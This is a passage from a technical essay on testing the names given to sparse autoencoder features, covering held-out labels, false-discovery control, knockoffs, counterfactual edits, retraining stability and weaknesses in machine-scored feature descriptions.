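The feature that best matches a concept may itself be best described by a different concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give an example in which several features fire on tigers and one of them also fires on cars. A search for the feature that best matches "tiger" can return that one, even though a search for the feature's best description should return "tiger or car". Searching in both directions is therefore worthwhile, and a name that appears in only one is suspect.

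### When a concept has no single feature

Taking the single best feature assumes that the SAE gives each concept its own feature, but often it doesn't. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several narrower features. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "mathematics" splitting into features such as algebra and geometry. If three such features each fire on a third of the mathematical texts and on nothing else, each has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.5. A feature that fires on every mathematical text and on an equal number of other texts has an F1 of 0.67, so it is the one labelled "mathematics".

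In an example of feature absorption from Jin and colleagues, a "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short" or "small", which have their own features. A feature that misses 35% of true cases this way, with no false positives, has an F1 of 0.79. That score looks like an ordinary mediocre match, even though the misses all fall on words with their own features.

The training loss encourages an SAE to combine a general factor and a specific one into a single feature. Suppose an input contains both, each with strength 1, in perpendicular directions. Two separate features add $1+1=2$ to the activity penalty, while one feature pointing in the combined direction reconstructs the same vector and adds only $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$. If the SAE instead limits the number of active features, the combined feature counts as one instead of two. Jin and colleagues prove that, in a two-feature model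 with equally good reconstruction, both kinds of SAE favour the combined feature.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) shows absorption in artificial data where factor 1 occurs only with factor 0. The trained SAE had a feature whose output direction matched factor 0 perfectly but which switched off whenever factor 1 was present. Labelled examples of factor 0 would reveal this failure if some of them also contained factor 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in language models, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. In these measurements, a probe (a small classifier trained on labels) defines the concept's direction, so an error in the probe can look like absorption.

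### Matching a concept to a group of features

Klotz and colleagues deal with splitting by matching each concept to a small group of features. Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, works as follows:

1. Start with an empty group and a list of all the labelled cases of the concept, called the residual.
2. Score every feature against the residual and take the best one.
3. Add it to the group, which fires whenever at least one member fires.
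4. If the group's F1 against the full set of labels has not increased, drop the new feature and stop.
5. Otherwise, delete the cases on which the new feature fires from the residual, and return to step 2 unless the group has reached its maximum size, $k$.

Take ten examples, with the concept present in examples 1 to 5, and three features:

| Feature | Fires on | F1 in round one (residual 1–5) | F1 in round two (residual 4–5) |
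|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The algorithm selects feature A in round one. A covers examples 1 to 3, so only 4 and 5 remain, and it selects B in round two. Together, A and B fire on examples 1 to 6, which include all five true cases and one false alarm. Their F1 is $10/11\approx0.91$, so the algorithm keeps B. Including C would add three more false alarms and lower F1 to 0.71, so the algorithm stops at two features.

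Taking the two features with the highest individual scores would have selected A and C. But C fires on everything A fires on, so the pair scores 0.67, worse than A alone. Klotz and colleagues saw the same problem in practice. With groups of ten features from one type of SAE with 2,048 features, selecting by individual score achieved 0.16 on photographs of everyday scenes, and matching pursuit achieved 0.40.

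The researchers recommend replacing F1 in step 2 with

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $\beta=0.5$. This favours precision, which makes sense because later members of the group can find missed cases, but no later member can cancel a false alarm.

For the same reason, the algorithm can't handle every way a concept may be distributed across features. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with a "striped belly" attribute that an SAE has split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A group that fires on either would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies. Detecting the concept requires a group that fires only when both features do, which is how Zhang and colleagues combine features. The algorithm can also fail under absorption if hundreds of word-specific features cover the cases a general feature misses, because a group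 of three would recover very few of those cases.

### Subtracting what random weights achieve

Klotz and colleagues tested the method on two image collections. CUB has photographs of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. COCO has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They ran the images through two existing vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and trained four types of SAE on the resulting vectors, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

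Raw scores from these dictionaries aren't comparable across sizes, because the best of 4,096 random features will usually fit the labels better than the best of 128. When the researchers matched an SAE with random weights, its average F1 rose steadily with dictionary size for both vision models and both image collections. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, matched the same way.

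After the subtraction, groups of up to three features scored higher than single features for all four types of SAE, and selection with $\beta=0.5$ tended to work best. Bigger dictionaries did not always help. On CUB with CLIP, the best size was 256 features for one type of SAE, 512 for another and 2,048 for a third. Scores on COCO were notably higher, which the researchers attribute to its smaller set of more distinct concepts. On CUB, even the best SAEs scored well below a probe trained directly on CLIP's vectors, so the vectors held much information about the attributes that no small group of features captured. Matching also measures only correlation. When the researchers edited one attribute of an image at a time, a higher matching score did not always mean a more reliable response.

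The untrained baseline accounts for chance matches among many candidates, but an SAE can beat it without having learned meaningful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values while the rest adapted to the data. These partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on a test of how well individual features pick out labelled concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

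An average baseline is also better suited to comparing dictionaries than to approving individual names. *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a protein-folding language model, names a feature only if it predicts the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size does. 13.7% of the trained features received a name, compared with 1.1% of the untrained ones. If the untrained figure is a fair estimate of how often features receive names by chance, about one in twelve of the trained features' names is a coincidence.

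### Matching with only tens of labels

CUB has nearly 12,000 images and COCO more than 100,000. With 20 labelled images, the same procedure can produce excellent scores from nothing.

If an SAE has 4,096 features and a random 32 of them are active on each image, then for each of the five images that contain the concept, about 28 features will fire on that image and on none of the other 19. Combining three of these features, each from a different image, gives an F1 of 0.75, and combining five, one from each image, gives a perfect score. Favouring precision doesn't help, because each of these features already has perfect precision on the labelled set.

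An untrained SAE would score about as well on these 20 images, so subtracting its score would expose the problem but not identify the right feature. Identifying it requires reducing the number of candidates before anyone looks at the labels. For example, a feature that fires at random on a quarter of all images has about a 1 in 700 chance of reaching an F1 of 0.8 or more on the 20 labelled ones. The chance that at least one such feature reaches that score is 1.4% with ten independent candidates and over 99% with 4,096.

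Feature descriptions are a quick way to draw up a shortlist, because partly wrong descriptions can still identify the right ten features. It then makes sense to fix the threshold in advance, match single features only, and use the labels on inputs where the shortlisted features fire, plus a random sample of the rest. Matching groups of features should be left until there are enough labels for each added feature to detect several more true cases.

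HMMs rarely have this problem because they have so few states. Twenty reliable labels from different animals might well be enough to name three states, but would be far too few for an open search through an SAE's features.

### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

In the InterPLM study, Simon and Zou applied the procedure with plenty of labels. They used ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences roughly as a language model is trained on text, with amino acids in place of words. They trained SAEs on each of its six layers and compared the features with annotations from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of a large protein database. The annotations covered 433 concepts, including binding sites, structural patterns and domains, which are distinct sections of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long.

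Counting recall per amino acid didn't work for domains. One feature fired on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a section found in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision was perfect on all 45 examples in the test set, but its recall was 0.011 because it missed the rest of the domain. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid and recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere inside it. Recall became 1.0, and F1 rose from about 0.02 to 1.0. This method suits finding which proteins contain the domain. But the feature doesn't mark where the domain begins and ends, so "two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains" would be a more accurate name than "tyrosine recombinase domain".

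Simon and Zou counted a feature or neuron as matching a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on both halves of the data. The best layer had 2,548 matching features, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons up to 15. As a control, they shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a biological concept, but hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid. A feature called "glycine" may therefore reveal little about what ESM-2 learned, since the input alone can produce such a feature.

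Many features shared a name, and some of those names were too narrow. Three features in one cluster were all labelled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", after a barrel-shaped structure in a family of bacterial proteins. The first was specific to that family and had an F1 of 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they fired on beta barrels in general. Those scores still passed the F1 threshold, so both features received a label that described only some of the structures they fired on.

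The database also has gaps. One feature fired strongly on a protein with no label for the Nudix motif, a short pattern that the feature otherwise tracked, and a second database confirmed that the protein had the motif. Missing labels make precision look too low. But a researcher who attributes every false positive to a missing label can never discover that a feature's name is wrong, so each case needs evidence from another source, such as the second database here.

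A feature can also score well against Swiss-Prot labels just by recognising the whole protein. If only one protein family has a certain binding site, a feature that detects the family may match the site fairly well. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) guards against this by taking the negative examples from the same proteins as the positive ones, so recognising the protein doesn't raise the score.

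### When to leave a feature unnamed

Fewer than 20% of the InterPLM features received a Swiss-Prot label. Some of the rest may represent concepts that biologists haven't annotated, and others may represent nothing in particular, but a low score can't distinguish between the two.

A feature should also stay unnamed if it fires on too few labelled examples. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts protein structures. One feature appeared to fire preferentially on the amino acid glutamine in disordered regions, the parts of a protein with no fixed shape. In their strictest check, the researchers removed every protein that had supplied any of the feature's example excerpts, including those not used to write its description. That left only 29 glutamines on which the feature fired. Disorder was 2.23 times as common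 among them as in the background, but the 95% interval ran from 0.82 to 3.60. Because that interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no preference, and the claim failed the check. Another feature had no firings left, so they could not test its name.

Sometimes only part of a label must be dropped. Another feature in the same study had a label that combined the amino acid proline with a particular context. The prolines it fired on were no more likely than other prolines to be in that context (ratio 0.94), so the evidence no longer supported the context part of the label.

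The number of features in a group also needs a limit. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per attribute, half of the CUB attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. They suspect that the SAE hasn't learned an attribute that needs so many.

A wrong name is hardest to reject when it scores well because the right one isn't on the list. The features that Klotz and colleagues matched to "orange upperparts" fired most strongly on four orange birds, but three were orange underneath. The features probably represent orange plumage anywhere on the bird, for which CUB has no single attribute. All four top images for a "sports ball" feature were tennis scenes, and at least one contained no visible ball. In such cases it is better to record the feature's number, its closest concept and the score, and leave the name blank until someone has labelled the broader concept.

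## Testing a name on examples not used to choose it

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, all unrelated to the concept, and each fires at random on half of all inputs. If the labelled set has five examples with the concept and five without it, a given feature matches all ten labels with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 16 features will match perfectly. With ten of each, the expected number falls to $16{,}384/2^{20}\approx 0.016$.

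Most SAE features fire much less often than half the time. A feature that fires with probability $r$ matches $a$ positives and $b$ negatives perfectly with probability $r^a(1-r)^b$, which is tiny when $r$ is small. But analysts rarely insist on a perfect match, because real features also miss cases. A feature that fires on three of the five positives and no negatives has an F1 of 0.75, which many people would accept. These are the expected numbers of chance matches among 16,384 features, with five positives and five negatives:

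| Firing rate | All five positives, no negatives | At least three positives, no negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 256 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 83 |
| 1% | 0.000002 | 0.15 |

More labels quickly rule out these accidental matches, but they are much less effective against real correlates. Suppose a feature tracks depth, and depth agrees with foraging on 95% of dives. The feature will match 20 labels perfectly with probability $0.95^{20}\approx 36\%$, and it has the same chance of matching the next 20. A feature that really tracks foraging but misses one dive in ten would usually match fewer labels.

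Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested candidate "reasoning" features that they had chosen by contrasting reasoning text with other text. They inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fired. Many of these features probably respond to words that often accompany reasoning, and testing them on more text of the same kinds would have kept confirming the wrong name.

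### Splitting the labels

The simplest protection against accidental matches is to divide the labels into a naming part and a testing part before any matching. The analyst uses the naming part to choose the feature, its threshold and the wording of the name, then scores the result once on the testing part. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, for example, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) choose the feature and threshold with the best F1 on training labels and report F1 on held-out ones. All the labels from one animal or document should go into the same part. If a name fails and the analyst chooses again, the old testing labels are no longer a fair test because their results influenced the new choice.

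When labels are scarce, splitting them leaves few examples for choosing a name. Suppose there are ten positives and ten negatives, and half of each go in the naming part. About 16 random features will match the naming part perfectly, along with the right feature if there is one. An analyst who picks one of these 17 at random will probably pick one that matched by chance. The test will almost certainly reject it, leaving the analyst with no name and no unused labels. It would be better to test all 17, because the expected number of random features that pass is $16/1{,}024\approx 0.016$.

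The same number would have survived if the analyst had used all 20 labels together. But splitting them gives an unbiased score for the chosen feature, however the analyst searched. This matters because real searches also try different thresholds, layers and groups of features, and nobody can say how many candidates that amounts to.

If there are too few labels to split, cross-fitting lets every label serve both purposes:

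1. Divide the 20 labels into five groups of four.
2. Set one group aside and choose the best feature on the other 16 labels.
3. Score that feature on the four labels set aside.
4. Repeat for each group, and pool the 20 results.

Each feature is tested only on labels that were not used to choose it. If all 16,384 features fire at random on half the inputs, at least one will almost always get 15 or more of the 16 naming labels right, but the pooled accuracy on the test labels will still average 50%.

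The pooled score evaluates the method of choosing a feature, not any single feature, because the five rounds may choose five different ones. If they do, the labels aren't enough to determine which feature should get the name. If all five rounds choose the same feature, that is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because any two rounds share 12 of their 16 naming labels.

### Naming many features at once

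A project that names a hundred features will get some of them wrong, even with separate testing labels. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted names that are wrong. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each of $m$ names gets a p-value, which is the probability that an irrelevant feature would do at least as well. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

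$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{kq}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ names. The false discovery rate is then at most $q$ if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use the procedure to turn tests of a feature's importance into a list of candidates for each task.

The procedure can correct for a search through the whole dictionary, so it can use all the labels without a split. But small labelled sets can't produce small p-values. If a feature fires on exactly the five positives out of ten examples, $p=1/252\approx 0.004$, because five firings can fall among ten examples in 252 ways, all equally likely by chance. With $m=16{,}384$ and $q=0.1$, accepting a single name requires a p-value below 0.0000061. With p-values of 0.004, the procedure would accept nothing unless about 650 features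 matched the labels perfectly.

With ten positives and ten negatives there are 184,756 arrangements, so a perfect match has a p-value of 0.0000054, which just passes. A shortlist also helps here. With ten candidates, the threshold for a single name is only $p\le 0.01$, and a perfect match on five positives and five negatives is enough to meet it.

### Knockoffs

SAE features overlap a lot, so a feature may correlate with a label only because it resembles another feature that carries the information. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature a fake copy for comparison. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged. The analyst constructs the copies without looking at the labels, so they contain no information about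 the labels beyond what is in the originals.

For Gaussian features there is a recipe. Let $X$ hold the activations, with one row per text and one column per feature, and subtract each column's mean. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features and $S$ a diagonal matrix that controls how far each copy departs from its original. If $U$ is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian noise and $LL^\top=2S-S\Sigma^{-1}S$, then the copies are

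$$\tilde X=X\,(I-\Sigma^{-1}S)+UL^\top.$$

Each copy has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other feature.

Enkhbayar then fits one logistic regression to the labels, using all the originals and all the copies, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Each feature's statistic is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's,

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

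A feature that adds nothing to the others is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with $W_j\le -t$, written $N_-(t)$, is therefore a fair estimate of how many useless features have $W_j\ge t$. If $N_+(t)$ is the number of all features with $W_j\ge t$, useless or not, the rule finds the smallest positive $t$ for which

$$1+N_-(t)\le q\,N_+(t)$$

and accepts those $N_+(t)$ features.

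Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation from an SAE with 32,768 features. The rule accepted 129 of those 512 at $q=0.1$.

He concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and three quarters don't. The second part doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold for lack of data or because another feature carries the same information. He also reports that the accepted features have statistics 5.4 times as large as the rejected ones, but the rule accepts features because their statistics are large. The only accuracy he gives, 77.4%, is on the sentences used for fitting. The guarantee concerns the average over repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 could be false.

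The guarantee also depends on the distribution of the features. SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero, so they are far from Gaussian. The feature with the third-highest statistic fires on only 5.2% of the sentences, while its Gaussian copy is nonzero on practically all of them. Swapping the two would be easy to notice, so the coin-flip argument holds only approximately here. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the Gaussian is a stand-in for the real distribution but doesn't test how much this matters, for example by running the method on shuffled labels.

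If the feature distribution is known, the guarantee holds for any number of labels, and estimating that distribution requires only unlabelled text. But with few labels the method will probably find nothing. Because of the 1 on the left-hand side of the inequality, a rule with $q=0.1$ must accept at least ten features or none at all. Twenty labels will rarely show that ten separate features each add something to the rest, so the rule will usually return an empty list, which satisfies the guarantee but names no features. Knockoffs are therefore unsuitable for checking three names with 30 examples, but they suit a project with thousands of labels and many features relevant to one concept.

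### What a perfect score is worth

Once a name has a score on untouched labels, the analyst needs to know how far that score could be from the truth. The usual formula, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless for a perfect score, because it gives 100% plus or minus nothing. An exact binomial interval works at any sample size. If a feature is right on $k$ of $n$ independent tests, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate at which $k$ or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. When all $n$ tests succeed, this is simply

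$$0.025^{1/n}.$$

Seven out of seven is therefore compatible with a true rate of 59%, and ten out of ten with 69%. Twenty out of twenty raises the lower end of the interval to 83%, and raising it above 90% takes 36 successes without a failure. A single failure lowers it considerably: nine out of ten gives an interval from 55.5% to 99.7%.

Precision and recall each need their own interval. If a feature fires on only seven of 40 test examples and all seven are correct, its precision could still be as low as 59%. The real interval is even wider when several labels come from the same animal or document. A cross-fitted score has only an approximate interval because its rounds share labels.

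None of this makes a score on the naming labels reliable. Each of the 16 random features from the start of this section matched all ten labels. The formula would give each an interval from 69% to 100%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

### Changing one thing in the input

Testing a name on held-out labels from the same source can reveal that the feature matched the concept only by chance in the examples used to choose the name. If the feature instead tracks something correlated with the concept, the name is still likely to pass, because the held-out examples usually contain the same correlation. To separate the concept from its correlates, one can compare the feature's activation on two inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible.

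Klotz and colleagues built such pairs for photographs of birds, covering 45 attributes. They gave an image generator a base photograph and a reference photograph showing the attribute, and asked it to change only that attribute while keeping the same bird, pose and background. For example, it might change a solid breast pattern to a spotted one. For everyday scenes, they removed every object of one kind, such as umbrellas. An automatic classifier checked the edits, and the researchers then discarded failures by hand.

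Their Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the features matched to an attribute respond. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires on the original image and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\hat z_i$ be the same for the edited image. If $I_{\text{add}}$ is the group of features matched to the added attribute and $I_{\text{rem}}$ the group matched to the removed one, then for each pair

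$$\delta_{\text{add}}=\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}\hat z_i-\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}z_i,\qquad
\delta_{\text{rem}}=\max_{i\in I_{\text{rem}}}\hat z_i-\max_{i\in I_{\text{rem}}}z_i.$$

Each difference is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

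Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" group switches on 60 times and off 5 times, and the "solid" group switches on 10 times and off 40 times. The score is $0.55-(-0.30)=0.85$, out of a possible 2. For the scenes, where objects are only removed, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero and the maximum is 1. A feature that really tracks the species or the background doesn't change, so it adds nothing to the score, however well it matched the labels.

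Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero. For trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $K$ largest activations, the match to bird attributes improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, both scores rose at first, but for three of the four types of SAE the TAPAScore got worse in the largest dictionaries while the match held steady or improved. Across all the SAEs, the two scores rose together on the bird images. On the scenes, the scores were nearly unrelated when Klotz and colleagues matched groups of features and negatively related when the researchers matched single features.

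This may be because a larger dictionary has more features that happen to fit whatever appears alongside an attribute in the labelled photographs, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Choosing the dictionary with the best matching score can produce worse names.

Even a few pairs can also provide useful evidence. Suppose an analyst makes ten pairs, the feature changes on seven of them, and all seven changes are in the right direction. If each direction were equally likely, this would happen once in 128 times. But pairs can rule out only explanations based on what the two inputs share. If an image generator always leaves slightly blurred feathers where it adds spots, a feature for blur will pass a test for spots. Changing "gripping" to "dull" in a review changes a particular word as well as the sentiment, so a test of a sentiment feature needs many different edits.

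The test also needs edits that shouldn't change whether the feature fires. For the candidate features that didn't fire on inserted tokens alone, Ma and colleagues had a language model produce two kinds of counterexample: text that contained no reasoning but made the features fire, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but stopped them firing. Either kind counts against the name "reasoning", and an ordinary labelled set would contain few of either.

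An analyst can't edit a whale's behaviour but can look for a foraging dive and a travelling dive of the same depth and duration. The killer whale model can separate two such dives only by the influence of neighbouring dives, so its "foraging" state would fail this test by construction. The state can still be useful for finding foraging dives, but "dives of the depth and duration typical of foraging" is a more accurate name.

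### Changing the feature itself

Paired inputs show what a feature responds to, while interventions on its activation show whether the model uses it. A feature whose activation varies with the model's output can still have little effect on that output, as an example from Guo, Li and Chen shows. The language model Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranks features by how their activations vary with the output put one feature first, but setting that feature to zero barely changed the probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

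They also prove that no amount of such ranking can, in general, show which features affect the output. For example, suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal on natural inputs, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. No statistic calculated from natural inputs can reveal which of the two matters.

A researcher with access to the model's weights has another source of information, the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output $F$ changes as each activation changes. If an intervention adds $\Delta(H)$ to the activations $H$, its approximate average effect is

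$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big],$$

and one backward pass through the model for each prompt is enough to calculate it. Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Among single features whose removal had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases. A linear regression of the output on the feature's activity predicted it in 17–35%. The regression's figure looks worse than guessing partly because it read only the last token of the prompt. It predicted no effect for features that fire only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

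The gradient approximation is reliable only for moderate changes. It broke down for most features pushed to five times their usual maximum, so anyone planning large interventions has to run them rather than rely on the gradient.

A feature's name can still be correct if intervening on the feature doesn't change the model's answer. For example, a feature can accurately detect mentions of Turkey even if the model doesn't rely on it to answer "Turkish".

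### Training the dictionary again

All these tests concern one trained SAE. Another SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, may not contain the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that SAEs with different starting weights shared only 30% of their features.

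In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. They counted a feature as reappearing if the other SAE had a feature whose output direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them and 10% in at most 5%.

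These figures are for TopK SAEs. Other types, with roughly the same number of features active at once, did better, usually at some cost in reconstruction:

| Type of SAE | Variance reconstructed | Stable features (in at least 95% of SAEs) | Unstable features (in at most 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (several sparsity levels at once) | 88% | 72% | 3% |
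| ReLU with an activity penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

The 30% and 75% figures don't contradict each other, because Paulo and Belrose used a different model, a dictionary eight times as large and a stricter way of counting. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) follow the same approach in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair features one to one, separately by input weights and by output directions, and count a match only when both pairings agree with similarities above 0.7. They compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that individual features have settled.

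In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after training on 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are arbitrary axes within a region that every SAE finds, much like the rotated size and brightness factors of a VAE. They tested the idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, including 20 features that lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

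Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. They argue that an SAE learns the most common true features first and adds rarer ones as it grows, so features from a small SAE should persist in larger ones. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Common features were more likely to persist. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones. Features for rare concepts, which are also the hardest to label, are therefore the least likely to be stable.

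An analyst can check a single name without collecting more labels. They retrain the SAE from several random starts, find the feature in each run whose output direction is closest to the named feature's, and score it on the same testing labels. The labels remain a fair test because these counterparts are chosen by direction alone. A weak match isn't enough. In one pair that Ghosh and colleagues matched with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature's description was about medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. The number of retrainings also matters, since a feature that reappears in five out of five could still have a true reappearance rate of only 48%. The equivalent for an HMM is to refit the model from several starting points, and with each animal left out in turn, and check whether the same dives are assigned to the named state.

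If the feature doesn't reappear in other runs, its name may still be correct for the dictionary in which it was found, and anyone using that fixed dictionary can keep it. But the name describes one way of dividing up the model's activations, and isn't evidence that the model treats the concept as a unit. Reappearance doesn't prove the name right either, because a stable feature for depth would return in every run and look like foraging each time. Checking for reappearance does catch some failures that descriptions miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get descriptions that scored well, but hardly any reappeared.

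## Checking machine-written feature descriptions

Language models write most descriptions of SAE features, and other language models usually check them. These checks can give high scores to features that represent nothing the model being studied has learned, as happened with the random-weight GPT-2. The meaning of a high score depends on how the test works.

### From activations to a description and a score

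The model that writes a description from a feature's activating texts is called the explainer. In *DECODE*, one explainer saw 20 texts per feature, five from each of four bands of activation strength. Another model, the scorer, then uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour. Three tests are common:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, pooled over all tokens.
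- In detection, as described earlier, the scorer predicts which whole texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, each text has some marked tokens, and the scorer says whether those tokens fit the description. The correct answer is "yes" if the feature fires on them.

Researchers usually report detection and fuzzing scores as AUC or as balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity. Random guessing gives 0.5 on either metric.

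The feature's activations determine which texts the explainer sees and which of the scorer's answers count as correct, but no one separately checks whether those texts contain the concept. Suppose a feature fires on sarcastic praise, and the explainer takes the sarcasm literally and writes "enthusiastic praise". If the scorer makes the same mistake on new texts, it will accept nearly all the sarcastic ones and reject most of the random texts used as negatives, because few of them praise anything. The description will score very well, although a person would say it is wrong about most of the texts that activate the feature.

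Using several explainers helps with careless errors, but less with errors the explainers share. *DECODE* treats agreement among three explainers as a sign of reliability but acknowledges that the explainers may share biases.

### Scoring well without the description

Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features and their descriptions, also stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for ways to answer these tests for 500 random features of a GPT-2 SAE without using the descriptions.

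One way to tell the positive examples from the negative ones is to check whether the middle token is marked. The positive examples are 17-token snippets cut around the feature's strongest activation. In 91% of them the peak is on the ninth token, so that token is nearly always marked, while in the negative examples it almost never is. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had taken the tests.

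Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the negatives were actually placed at random, they would fall on the ninth token about a fifth of the time. The rule would then score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models.

Counting the marks avoids this uncertainty. The code marks only the stronger activations in a positive example, but it uses the count of all active tokens to decide how many to mark in a negative one, so negatives average 3.6 marks and positives 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marks scores 0.969, regardless of where the marks in the negatives fall. On an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, whose snippets aren't centred on the peak, the same rule scores 0.981 and the language models score 0.794. This comparison covers only 27 tests of 12 features. At least one such rule beat the stored scorers on every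 stored fuzzing set that Chen measured.

There is a limit to what such rules can achieve. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks in positive and negative examples. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A rule that uses only the marks then has a balanced accuracy of at most

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big).$$

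If the two distributions are the same, this value is 0.5. The remedy is therefore to mark the negatives in the same numbers and positions as the positives. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test that uses it.

The open-source program delphi marks the same position in every negative example, so a rule that checks that position scores 0.978. The program also shows the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature, so part of the test reuses examples the description was based on.

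A crude prediction can also score well in simulation tests. OpenAI's 2023 release of neuron descriptions lists each neuron's five most strongly activating sequences first. Predicting activity on every token of those five sequences, and none elsewhere, gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions. GPT-4 was not given the order of the sequences, so it can't have used this method. But its score could still come largely from distinguishing active sequences from inactive ones, without identifying which words activate the neuron.

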